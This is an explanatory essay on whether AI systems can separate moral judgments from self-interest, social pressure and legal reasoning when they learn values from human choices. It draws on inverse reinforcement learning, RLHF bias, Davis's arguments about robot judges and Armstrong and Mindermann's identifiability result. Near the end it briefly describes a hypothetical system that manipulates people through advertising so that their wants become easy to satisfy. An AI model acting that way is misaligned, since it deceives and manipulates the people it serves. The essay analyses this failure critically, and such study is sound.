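# Whether AI systems can disentangle moral judgments from other motives behind human decisions

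## Why a choice does not show whether its motive was moral

Some AI systems learn what people want by observing what they do. Engineers like this method because behavior is plentiful and easy to record, and because nobody has managed to write human values down as a list of instructions. But people act from self-interest, worry about what others will think, and their reading of the law, as well as from moral conviction, and a record of their decisions does not show which of these motives was behind them.

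A collector for a children's hospital rings a doorbell, and the householder puts twenty euros in the tin. She may believe that people with money to spare ought to help sick children. She may want the collector, who lives three doors down, to think well of her. She may find it excruciating to refuse someone face to face, and would not have answered the door had she known who was there. Or she may have read that gifts to registered charities reduce her tax bill, so that giving twenty euros costs her less than twenty. Any one of these motives could produce the same gift, so the gift alone does not show which one did.

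### Four kinds of motive

A moral judgment is a person's own view of what is right or wrong to do, whether or not the person acts on it. A householder who thinks she ought to give to someone asking at her door, but shuts it anyway, has still made one. Psychologists use the phrase for several things, which Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, separates into evaluations of good and bad, norm judgments about what is permitted or required, judgments that an act was morally wrong, and blame. Norm judgments are closest to what a value-learning system needs, since people make them before acting, as guidance. Malle also reports that, even for imaginary decisions, people asked whether they would do something show a different pattern of answers from people asked whether it is permissible.

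Self-interest, which philosophers also call prudence, covers reasons based on how an act will benefit or disadvantage the person acting. Social pressure is the influence of expected approval, disapproval or awkwardness from other people. The two overlap because disapproval is also a disadvantage. But social pressure depends on who is present to see the choice, so it may disappear if the hospital asks by letter instead of through a neighbour.

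Legal interpretation means working out what the law requires, as distinct from what one thinks it should require. It differs from the other motives here because reading a statute does not by itself move anyone to act. The householder's reading of the tax rule leads to a gift because she wants to pay less tax; someone else might follow a rule because he fears a fine or thinks people ought to obey the law. Legal interpretation still needs its own heading because an observer who takes compliance with a rule for agreement with it mistakes a view about the law for a view about right and wrong.

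Moral motives also differ from kind ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry contrasts a man who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to with a man who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it. The first acts from a moral motive without any particular concern for the lender's good, so a system that looked for generosity would not detect his motive.

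Most acts have more than one motive. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a driver slows down near playing children because she cares about them and because she knows she could be punished for reckless driving if she hit one. The first motive is altruistic and the second is self-interested, and her caution comes from both. It is therefore often better to ask what she would have done without a given motive than to ask which motive she acted on. But if either motive alone would have made her slow down, removing one would not change what she does, and an observer who tested each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

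Some people deny that anybody ever acts for another's sake, which would make the whole problem disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* entry traces this dispute back to Plato's *Republic* and quotes Hobbes on the side of denial: "No man giveth but with intention of good to himself". One argument for this view is that every desire works like hunger, so a giver really wants the satisfaction of having given. The entry answers with the example of a parent who sets money aside so that her children will prosper after her death. She will not be there to enjoy it, and she cannot even be confident that it will work. The example shows that desires need not work like hunger, but it does not show how often people act on desires like the parent's, which is what we would want to know about the twenty euros.

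### From choices to values

Economists have an established way of setting motives aside. A revealed preference is a preference attributed to someone because of what they chose. If the householder gave money, she is said to have preferred giving it to keeping it. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, classical theories of utility began with preferences that had some definite content, such as pleasure, and derived choices from them. Revealed preference theory starts with choices instead, and treats a preference ordering as only a formal way of representing them. Economists then don't have to guess what people are thinking, but the word "preference" now covers whatever led to the choice.

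In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual behaviour. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage, in which Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) cites a related remark from the same essay, that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, including the chooser's own welfare. Because only the outcome is visible, the choice alone does not reveal the compromise behind it.

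Computer scientists reached the same conclusion in a different way. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to supply the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome and so represents what an agent is trying to achieve. This rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody is sure what to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, the engineer instead starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

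*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL and a related, older method from econometrics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. Its developers used the roads travellers took to estimate how people weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent, so IRL works at scale for at least one kind of human preference.

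People are not perfectly consistent, so the method needs a rule that connects values to choices and leaves room for surprises. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the usual one, which has its roots in Luce's work on human choice in 1959, as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here s is the situation (the doorstep, the tin, the neighbour) and a is one of the person's options. P(a | s) is the probability that she takes that option, and Q(s, a) is its value to her, counting later consequences as well as the immediate reward. The exponential function, exp, turns each value into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over every available option b makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly value affects her choice. At β = 0 she picks at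 random, and when β is large she almost always takes the most valuable option.

Suppose that giving is worth 2 units more to the householder than refusing, and that β is 1. The formula then puts the chance of a gift at about 88 percent. Of the 2 units, perhaps 1.5 come from conviction and 0.5 from the wish for a good name. Her neighbour has no opinion about the hospital, and all 2 of his units come from dread of an awkward refusal. Only the total enters Q, so the prediction for him is also about 88 percent, and a learner that watches both of them at their doors cannot tell them apart.

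The "noise" in the model may also include motives the researcher cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same formula by adding to each option a component of reward that the person observes and the researcher does not. On that reading, the householder seems erratic only because the researcher is missing some of her reasons, such as the fact that the collector is married to her boss. The derivation assumes that these hidden components average out to zero. Embarrassment at the door does not, because it pushes towards giving every time. Its effect ends up in the estimated value of giving, where it looks like generosity.

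There are simpler objections to the formula as a description of people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that someone who fitted it perfectly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which is not how people with limited time and attention decide. The formula also implies that the relative odds of two options never depend on which other options are available. Pitis defends this assumption for independent options but gives it up for similar ones. If the collector starts taking cards as well as cash, and each way of giving is worth the same 2 units, the predicted chance of a gift rises from 88 to about 94 percent only because there are now two ways to give.

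### Why the mixture matters to a machine

A driver's motives hardly matter for route-finding. One driver avoids hills because they bore him and another because her clutch is failing, but an app can give both a flat route whatever their reasons.

Values are different because engineers infer a reward function to use it where they have no demonstrations, and in new situations different motives can lead to different choices. For example, the householder might have an AI assistant manage her donations. If she gave from conviction, the assistant should find the hospital where her money does the most good, whether or not anyone comes to the door. If she gave to protect her reputation, an assistant faithful to her choices will prefer charities that print lists of donors. If she gave because she could not bear to refuse, it will keep paying whoever asks most insistently. A system that copies all her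 motives copies her vanity, fear and habits along with her conviction, and a system that serves those motives also works to satisfy them.

A milder version of this problem already affects language models. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model uses the two-option case of the formula above, usually with the same β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats people's departures from their real preferences as random. Many are systematic, because cognitive biases push judgments in particular directions. The reward model therefore learns these biases, and language models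 trained on it reproduce or even amplify them.

Horter and colleagues' remedy is to have another language model estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a bias, and to lower β for the suspicious ones so that they count for less. Even when biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, models trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the correction. This is encouraging, but the tests used questions that have a right answer. One of the two datasets consists of 205 multiple-choice items on errors such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy, each with its correct option marked. There is no such answer key for the gift of twenty euros. Giving out of embarrassment involves no mistake in logic or arithmetic, so someone must decide that embarrassment should not count before the gift can be marked as the wrong kind of evidence.

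### What people can tell about motives

Asking the householder may not settle whether her motive was moral, because she may not know. Kant gives a reason to doubt that she does in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785).

Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, including children. This treats customers honestly, but it is also good business where trade is brisk, so the prices don't prove that the merchant acts on principles of honesty. Kant concludes that the merchant acted purely for gain, which the example doesn't establish. Profit is enough to explain the fixed price, but the merchant may also have had a moral motive.

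Later in the book Kant extends this doubt to a person's own motives. Someone who examines themselves as closely as possible may find no motive except duty that could have led them to make a great sacrifice. Kant says a hidden impulse of self-love could still have been the real cause, and "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives". He holds that moral worth depends on inner principles that nobody sees, and that a dispassionate observer of human conduct keeps finding self-interest, which he calls "the dear self".

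This pessimism was not a problem for Kant, because he never planned to learn morality from conduct. The passage is part of his argument that moral principles come from reason and cannot come from experience. He adds that it is bad advice to try to get morality from examples, because one must judge an example by moral principles before taking it as a model. For anyone who does want to learn morality from conduct, this objection is a bigger problem than the doubt about hidden incentives. That doubt is only about whether we can be completely certain of a motive, and a learner can do a good deal without complete certainty.

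People guess at each other's motives quickly, often without meaning to, and from early childhood. Psychologists have identified many of the cues they use, such as who gained from the act, what the person gave up, how much effort they made, how fast they decided, and what they seemed to feel afterwards. These guesses affect moral judgments. Observers think worse of a man who volunteers at a homeless shelter to win over a woman who works there than of a man who does the same at a coffee shop, though only the first has helped anyone. The guesses also help people predict who will behave well next time.

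People may not judge others' motives accurately. When the cues are ambiguous, they rely on what they already believe about human nature, and they tend to overestimate self-interest. For example, they underestimate how many paid blood donors would have donated without payment, and they attribute more selfish motives to political opponents than to their own side. People who are being observed also try to influence how their motives appear, for instance by turning down a payment so that a good deed looks less selfish. In much of this research, the experimenters told participants what the motive was, so the results show how people use a known motive more than how well they detect one. Human judgments of motives are therefore an unreliable standard for training an AI system to identify them.

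There are four competing views on whether an AI system could isolate the moral part of human decisions. The first is that sorting moral motives from others already requires moral judgment, so a system with no moral outlook of its own could not begin. The second, more mathematical, is that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to determine a person's values, because different values combined with different ways of deciding lead to the same acts. The third, more optimistic, is that good models can separate the motives, given choices from circumstances that vary in the right ways. The fourth is that AI systems should rely less on choices and learn from what people say is right and from norms they have agreed on. Which view is right depends on four questions. Can researchers use experiments, such as field experiments on charitable giving, to distinguish moral concern from self-interest and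 social pressure? Can anyone distinguish a judge's moral views from the law the judge applies? Are stated moral judgments clearer evidence than choices? Does identifying the moral reasons behind an act require already having a moral standpoint?

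## The view that sorting out moral motives already takes moral judgment

Joshua P. Davis, a law professor, makes the fullest case for this view in *Law Without Mind* (2018), which asks whether computers could replace judges. He expects computers to become better than people at describing the law and predicting what courts will do, but he doubts that they can judge right and wrong. He objects to the idea that a computer could get around this limit by predicting people's moral judgments instead, because human decisions mix moral reasons with other reasons, and the computer would have to make moral judgments to pick out the moral ones.

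### Three routes to a moral machine

Davis considers three ways to make a machine act morally. Engineers could give it principles, let it learn from particular cases, or have it predict what people would judge to be right.

Relying on principles, which Davis calls the top-down approach, is difficult because people disagree about them. In a 2009 survey he cites, 26 percent of philosophy faculty accepted or leaned toward deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Another 24 percent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 18 percent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The remaining 32 percent favoured something else.

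Agreement would not be enough either, because Davis thinks moral judgments are "local", meaning that they depend on the setting. In one of his examples, engineers give a self-driving car a reasonable principle, which is to save as many lives as it can on average. A drunk driver veers into its path, and the car can protect either him or a child crossing the street. If it protects the child, she has a 55 percent chance of surviving and the driver has a 5 percent chance, for an average of 0.6 lives saved. If it protects the driver, he has a 95 percent chance and the child has a 5 percent chance, for an average of 1.0. The car therefore protects the man who caused the danger, and the child almost certainly dies. Davis thinks this might well be the wrong choice. The engineers could add a rule about drunk drivers, but they would soon need another for a driver who swerves because he is having a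 heart attack.

In the bottom-up approach, a machine learns from cases, which is closer to how children acquire morality. But someone must tell the machine which action was right in each case, or it needs a moral sense of its own. If it simply learns from what people did, it also learns from their self-interest, mental shortcuts and prejudices. Davis finds it "unclear even in principle" how a computer could separate these from moral reasons.

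Davis illustrates the danger with a company where men harass female colleagues. Some of the women become discouraged and their work suffers, while others complain and their managers retaliate. A computer that learns from the company's evaluations, raises and promotions will predict that women perform worse than men. The prediction will fit the records, but if the company relies on it, it will keep penalizing women for the effects of their mistreatment. To avoid that, someone has to decide that the pattern is an injustice to correct, and Davis does not think a computer can yet do so.

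To develop its own moral sense instead, Davis suspects, a machine would need emotions and empathy, and so something close to subjective experience. But a machine with its own experiences might reach moral conclusions that people would reject, such as that machines' interests should come first.

If a machine predicts the moral judgments that people would make and acts on them, engineers seem to need neither an agreed moral theory nor a machine with feelings.

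### Holmes's prophecies and Hart's objection

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued that the law is nothing more than "prophecies of what courts will do in fact". He asked his readers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who has no interest in right and wrong and only wants to know what the courts will do to him. Davis adapts this definition to AI systems, for which morality would be a prophecy of the moral judgments people will in fact make.

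The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected to Holmes's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A forecast may help the bad man, but a judge can't work out how to rule by predicting her own ruling, because that ruling is what she is trying to decide.

Davis has a partial answer to Hart that was not available to Holmes. The machine predicts the moral judgments that human judges, or other people who interpret the law, would make, so it does not have to predict its own ruling. Because those people form their views independently of the machine, its predictions about them can be right or wrong, and the circularity Hart described disappears.

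Another difficulty is that a prediction about an unsettled point of law usually gives several possible answers with different probabilities. Davis points out that having the machine always pick the most probable one is itself a moral choice, since it assumes that the most common view ought to win. Judges may share a misunderstanding or an unconscious prejudice, and then the most common view would be predictably wrong.

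### How prediction becomes circular

Davis's main objection to prediction has four premises:

1. People's decisions come from moral reasons mixed with prudence (self-interest), mental shortcuts, biases and other influences.
2. To predict people's moral judgments, and not only their decisions, a machine must extract the moral reasons and ignore the rest.
3. A machine cannot tell which reasons are the moral ones without making moral judgments of its own.
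4. The purpose of prediction was to spare the machine from making moral judgments.

If all four premises are true, prediction cannot replace moral judgment. A machine would need that judgment to pick out the moral reasons, and without it would predict the whole mixture of moral and other reasons. Davis words the third premise more cautiously, writing that it is "not clear" how a machine could separate the reasons unless it judged right and wrong for itself.

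The argument is strongest when the same pattern could come from either principle or prejudice. Suppose judges give shorter sentences to defendants who have jobs. Some judges may think it wrong to take away a family's income, which is a moral reason. Others may want to be re-elected and know that voters in their county favor leniency for working people. Others may just feel more at ease with defendants whose lives resemble their own. They all hand down the same sentences. Data from another hundred thousand cases would make the estimated effect of having a job more precise, but would not show how much of that effect comes from moral reasons.

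A human lawyer who noticed this pattern could ask whether having a job ought to make a difference. If she thought it should not, she could treat the pattern as a fault in the case law and advise accordingly. Davis says that lawyers may try to correct the law in this way, whereas a computer that found a pattern of discrimination might reinforce it. Engineers could hire people to mark which reasons in the rulings were moral, but the machine would then depend on those people's moral judgments and would need more of them for each new kind of case.

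The argument depends most on the third premise, and critics can reply that an observer may recognise someone's moral reasons without having a moral view of its own. The other premises are easier to accept. The example of the twenty-euro gift at the door showed how one act can come from several motives, and Davis only adds that the same is true of judges.

### The judge, the lawyer and the retired man

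A robot judge would learn from the rulings of human judges. Davis thinks that, because moral judgments are local, it would need many rulings on cases similar to the one before it, and that moral principles from ordinary life would not be an adequate substitute. Human judges would therefore have to keep working. If robots took over every court, there would be no new human rulings, and the old ones would become less relevant as new kinds of dispute came up. This is a good argument against replacing all human judges, but a court system could still give most cases to machines and enough to people to keep the data current.

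The robot judge would also have to separate the moral reasons in those rulings from everything else that influenced them. Davis concludes that its predictions would be a second-best approximation of the moral judgments a human judge would make. He admits in a footnote that human judgments may not be better. If people are often wrong about morality, a machine that departs from their judgments at random might be closer to the truth as often as further from it. He replies that this much scepticism would be a reason to stop making moral judgments. He could also have replied that the errors would not be random. If judges tend to favour people like themselves, a machine that learns from their rulings will err in the same direction.

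A robot lawyer would not run out of data as long as people served as judges, but court outcomes are a poor guide to what a lawyer may do. A court may dismiss a murder case because the prosecution lacks evidence. That does not make murder legal for anyone who leaves no evidence, and a lawyer who helped a client plan such a murder would be acting unethically. The dismissal follows a rule about when courts may convict, not about what clients may do. A robot lawyer that learned only from outcomes could correctly predict that no court would convict, and so give its client terrible advice.

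Davis also discusses a real case in which a company treated the law much as Holmes's bad man would. Ford's design of the Pinto made injury in a rear-end collision unusually likely, and an injured motorist sued. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court held that a manufacturer could owe punitive damages if it treated compensation for victims as part of the cost of doing business instead of fixing the defect. The court evidently expected Ford to do more than predict what it would have to pay. Davis accepts that the ruling does not prove that companies have a moral duty to obey the law, since Ford could treat punitive damages as one more cost.

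The third example comes from *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that a care robot could work out what a retired man values by watching what he does. Davis replies that the man may be "a hypocrite, a liar, a cheat, and a thief". The robot would then presumably learn to help him lie, cheat and steal, even if he admits that these things are wrong.

This example is simpler than the robot judge example, because the man has a clear moral judgment and acts against it. The robot mistakenly assumes that he thinks what he does is right. It could correct this mistake by asking him, provided he answered honestly. Asking judges would help less, because they may not know how far self-interest or prejudice has affected their rulings.

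Davis also cites the state of AI in 2018 to support his doubts. He wrote that AI had beaten the best human player at Go but had not learned to make arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher. This comparison is much weaker now that chatbots can discuss moral philosophy at length. The circularity argument does not depend on it, since a machine that argues well about ethics may still be unable to find the moral reasons in a set of court rulings.

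### Fit and justification

To get from moral judgment to law, Davis also needs to claim that judges have to make moral judgments. Legal philosophers disagree about this. Legal positivists hold, roughly, that one can say what the law is without judging what it should be, while natural lawyers hold that saying what the law is sometimes requires moral judgment.

Davis's own position, Legal Dualism, is that the answer depends on why someone is reading the law. An investor who wants to know whether a company might face lawsuits is best served by a list of possible rulings and the odds of each. She does not need to know which ruling would be right, and a computer could draw up her list. But a judge has to choose one reading when the legal sources support more than one, and Davis thinks that choice requires moral judgment.

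He describes that choice in terms borrowed from Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher who said that interpreting the law means judging both how well a reading matches the existing statutes and precedents ("fit") and how morally attractive it makes the law ("justification"). For example, the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. To assess fit, a judge deciding whether a new punishment is lawful can study what the words meant when they were adopted and which punishments courts have allowed since. If two readings fit about equally well, she also has to ask which would make the law more just.

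Dworkin imagined an ideal judge called Hercules who could assess both fit and justification perfectly. Davis gives the same name to his imaginary computer program, but thinks it might be able to assess only fit. Assessing fit means finding patterns in a large body of text, which computers may soon do better than people. Assessing justification takes moral judgment, so Davis doubts that a computer could do it at all.

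The two halves are harder to separate than this suggests, and Davis (2019) calls them "nested" in *Artificial Wisdom?*. Before a judge can measure how well a reading fits, she must decide what it has to fit: the plain words of the statute, the legislative debates behind it, or the structure of the law as a whole. That decision depends partly on which method would make the legal system more just. Someone would therefore have to settle some moral questions before the program could begin, although Davis still thinks its assessments of fit would be useful.

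In 2019 he also broadens the argument, so that the case for keeping human judges no longer depends on natural law theory being right. Even strict positivists such as Joseph Raz and Scott Shapiro, he notes, accept that judges use moral judgment when they apply the law, whatever they think about its role in identifying the law. Shapiro's example is legal standards such as "unreasonableness", which a court may be unable to apply without taking a moral view.

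Davis does concede in *Law Without Mind* that computers may be able to assign odds to the moral judgments people would make, including their judgments about justification. He suggests that AI might even become better than people at describing what people believe about right and wrong, because those beliefs are social facts. In his view, it would still be unable to determine what is in fact right.

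This concession is hard to reconcile with the circularity argument, because a machine must already have separated people's moral judgments from their decisions to some degree before it can assign probabilities to the judgments. Davis acknowledges the problem, warning in more than one footnote that machines may have trouble separating moral judgments from other motives, but he does not say how much trouble. If it is slight, his argument shows only that the predictions will be imperfect, as human predictions are. The probabilities would be of little use if the trouble is severe.

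### The first-person perspective

In the 2019 essay, Davis argues that moral judgment may require a first-person perspective, the point of view of a conscious being who has to decide something, and that AI may be unable to have one. If so, engineers who accept that sorting motives takes moral judgment would fail if they tried to build a machine that has it.

The link between morality and a point of view is easiest to see if moral claims only express desires. A desire has to belong to someone, so there could be no moral judgment without a being that wants things. Davis thinks the link probably holds even if moral claims can be true or false. He says that when people call morality subjective, they often confuse the idea that moral questions have no right answers with the idea that only a being with subjective experience can find the answers. He takes no side on whether right answers exist,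 but argues that the second idea could be true even if they do.

A machine without this perspective would have to rely on what people perceive as right and wrong, and Davis describes three ways this could go wrong. New circumstances may call for moral judgments that nobody has yet made. Values change over time, so old judgments go out of date. The machine would also copy the errors people make out of ignorance, confusion or self-interest. More sophisticated methods have the same weakness. The philosopher John Rawls described a process called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. To follow this process, a machine would need people to supply the principles, the judgments about cases, and the rules for settling conflicts between them.

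The claim that AI cannot have a first-person perspective rests on the limits of science. Davis finds that scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the self are of little help to someone making a decision. For instance, a woman who becomes convinced that free will is an illusion still has to choose what to do on a rainy Saturday, and her new belief doesn't help her choose. Davis infers that science has not captured the first-person perspective. Since science seems able to explain everything a computer does, computers may not have such a perspective.

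This is the weakest step in the essay. Science also describes the human brain from the outside, yet people have a first-person perspective. A gap in the scientific account of experience therefore doesn't show which physical things can have experiences. Davis raises this difficulty himself when he asks what is so special about human biology. He allows that computers may someday have subjective experience, and says only that nobody can yet specify what conditions that would require. He presents the essay as the beginnings of an argument, and its conclusion as a possible limit on AI.

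### The argument since 2022

Davis still emphasizes consciousness in his later work but is more careful about his philosophical commitments. In his chapter in a Cambridge handbook, *AI, Ethics, and Law* (2022), he tries to address the deep problems only as far as a practical framework requires. He concludes that people may continue to have a role in supervising AI on ethical and legal matters.

In the same year Davis changed his mind about lawyers in *Of Robolawyers and Robojudges*. In 2018 he had thought that a robot lawyer would have as much difficulty as a robot judge in separating moral judgments from other motives. He now distinguished between two abilities that AI would need for legal work, abduction and purposive reasoning. Philosophers usually define abduction as reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, though Davis loosely equates it with common sense. Purposive reasoning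 means forming goals. He predicted that AI would probably make progress on abduction but not on forming goals, and concluded that we might welcome robot lawyers but should resist robot judges.

The prediction about abduction also affects the older argument, because working out why a judge ruled as she did means finding the best explanation for her ruling. If machines become good at this, they may be able to tell that one judge was worried about re-election and another about a defendant's children. They would still have to classify the first worry as self-interested and the second as moral, and Davis believes that step takes moral judgment.

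In *Robojudges*, a short article from March 2022, Davis calls his answers "preliminary and admittedly speculative". He was then writing a book for Cambridge University Press, listed in the article's author note as *Unnatural Law*.

Other legal scholars have since taken up the first-person claim. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, lists the law's reliance on first-person moral judgment among the reasons to doubt that AI can make law with the same legitimacy as human law. Unlike Davis's circularity problem, Avery's concern is whether a machine's rulings should count as law even if it copied human legal reasoning perfectly. That question would remain even if the machine could sort every motive correctly. Judges have begun to use AI for parts of their work. Avery recounts how Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, asked ChatGPT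 to summarise an area of law and put the result in a judgment. Birss already knew what the summary should contain, so he could check it himself.

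## The view that behaviour alone cannot fix a person's values

Davis's argument concerned which of a person's motives are moral. Computer scientists have found a more basic difficulty, which is that an observer cannot tell what a person wants from her behaviour without knowing how well she pursues it. If a woman keeps losing to her nephew at chess, the same moves could mean that she is trying to win and playing badly, or that she is trying to lose and playing well.

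In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no amount of behaviour determines a person's reward function unless the observer assumes something about how she makes decisions. They also argued that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, is not a strong enough assumption.

### Policies, planners and rewards

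A policy, written π, lists what a person does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number, here between −1 and 1. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, laziness, forgetfulness and bias. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that collects the most reward, while a procrastinator's planner returns one that collects less.

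A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if together they produce exactly that policy:

p(R) = π

The observer wants to find R. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π, including what she would do in situations she never meets. More data can't help, but the equation still has two unknowns, p and R.

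The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy is compatible with every reward function. Whatever the householder does, someone can go on believing that her only goal is to annoy hedgehogs, provided he also believes that she is very bad at pursuing it.

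### Three explanations of the same gifts

Suppose collectors for a children's hospital and a donkey sanctuary both ring a householder's bell. She gives to the hospital but not to the sanctuary. Below are three explanations of her choice, each with what an AI assistant would do if it believed that explanation and tried to give her what she values.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What the assistant would do |
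|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Hospital: give +1, refuse −1. Donkeys: give −1, refuse +1 | Takes the option with the highest number | Give to the hospital and refuse the donkeys |
| Perverse | Hospital: give −1, refuse +1. Donkeys: give +1, refuse −1 | Takes the option with the lowest number | Refuse the hospital and give to the donkeys |
| Habitual | Every option is worth 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the options are worth | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

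All three explanations predict the same two decisions. In the perverse explanation, she wants the opposite of what the competent householder wants but always chooses the opposite of what she wants, so the two reversals cancel out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build explanations like these for any policy. In their general version of the competent explanation, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else. This implies that when she posted a cheque to the wrong address, she wanted it to go there.

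Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, which affects even people who make no mistakes. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, an expert's behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Suppose someone pays a traveller a bonus for entering each town and charges her the same amount for leaving it. Every route between the same two places gains or loses the same total, so her best route stays the same, and an observer can't tell whether she cares about the bonuses. In symbols, a reward function r gives the same behaviour as

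r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where h gives each situation any number one likes, E[h(s′)] is the average of that number over the situations that may follow, and γ is the weight she puts on the future.

A person's behaviour can supply much less information than an observer needs to work out her values. With ten situations and two options in each, a formula from Rawat and Rust gives 211 unknown numbers, which cover her rewards, her beliefs about what follows from each act, and her patience. Her behaviour supplies only 10. An observer can fit that behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each act equal to the logarithm of how often she does it, but this only restates her behaviour in another form. The error shows up when her circumstances change, such as the roads available to a driver, because reward functions that agreed about the old roads can disagree about the new ones.

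Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this milder ambiguity can be resolved by watching someone in two environments where the same acts have sufficiently different consequences, which can reveal the reward function up to a constant. This does not help distinguish between the three explanations in the table, because a perverse householder who moves to a new town is still perverse and still does exactly what a competent one would do.

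### Why simple explanations don't win

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually keep the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later essay, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists would drop the angels as needless, but keeping them would do no practical harm, because no experiment could distinguish the two theories.

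With preferences, the choice does matter, because an AI system will act on the reward it has inferred and is serving. One of the essay's readers gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. He may want it, or he may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Because people who try heroin tend to want more, a system could also decide that people really want it and that avoiding it is a mistake.

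To test whether simplicity could settle such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Applying a compatible planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, the habitual explanation needs only another line or two of code: follow this policy, and set every reward to zero. It is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and so is the general version of the competent explanation. A sensible explanation can also be turned into its opposite by adding little more than two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward.

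The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation, the one people would accept, is longer than these. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify which of a person's acts are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really valued would need to include how far off each price was. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists tested the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambling, participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

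The claim that the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one is the weakest part of the case. If people's brains contain something like goals and something like a planning process, then the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour may have to include both, even if that makes it long, and a search for simple explanations would find the sensible one first. Small differences in length also matter. Simplicity is usually turned into probability by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. Whether the minus signs in the perverse explanation add ten bits or none depends on the programming language, and in some languages the perverse explanation might be shorter.

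A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised a similar concern about the size of the constants in an earlier draft. The reviewer still expected the main claim to hold, and increased the paper's score after reading the reply. Another reviewer complained that the paper discussed human irrationality without involving any humans.

### How wrong an assistant could be

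The usual measure of this kind of error is regret, the reward that the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward that the chosen policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann take a result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on AI systems with corrupted reward signals. Under that result, whatever an assistant does, some reward function compatible with everything it has seen would give it at least half of the largest possible regret.

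For a single choice between two charities with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always picks the hospital loses the full 2 if the householder's true reward is −1 for the hospital and 1 for the donkeys. If it flips a coin, it loses 1 on average, both in that case and in the opposite one. No strategy has a smaller worst-case average loss than the coin flip.

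This is a bound on the worst case, which includes people who want the reverse of everything they choose. An ordinary assistant with ordinary assumptions won't necessarily do nearly as badly. But if it does better, that must be because of its assumptions, since the data don't rule out the worst case.

Wrong assumptions could also encourage manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. If a system assigns even a small probability to the idea that such purchases show what people want, its best strategy by its own measure may be to push them towards wants that are very easy to satisfy.

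### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning system needs normative assumptions, which they define as key assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. They compare their result with David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise. In their version, the person's behaviour corresponds to what is, and her reward function corresponds to what ought to be.

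Engineers already make assumptions of this kind, including the exponential formula in the doorstep example. The formula reasonably rules out the perverse householder, but it also counts embarrassment as part of the value of giving, which is much more debatable.

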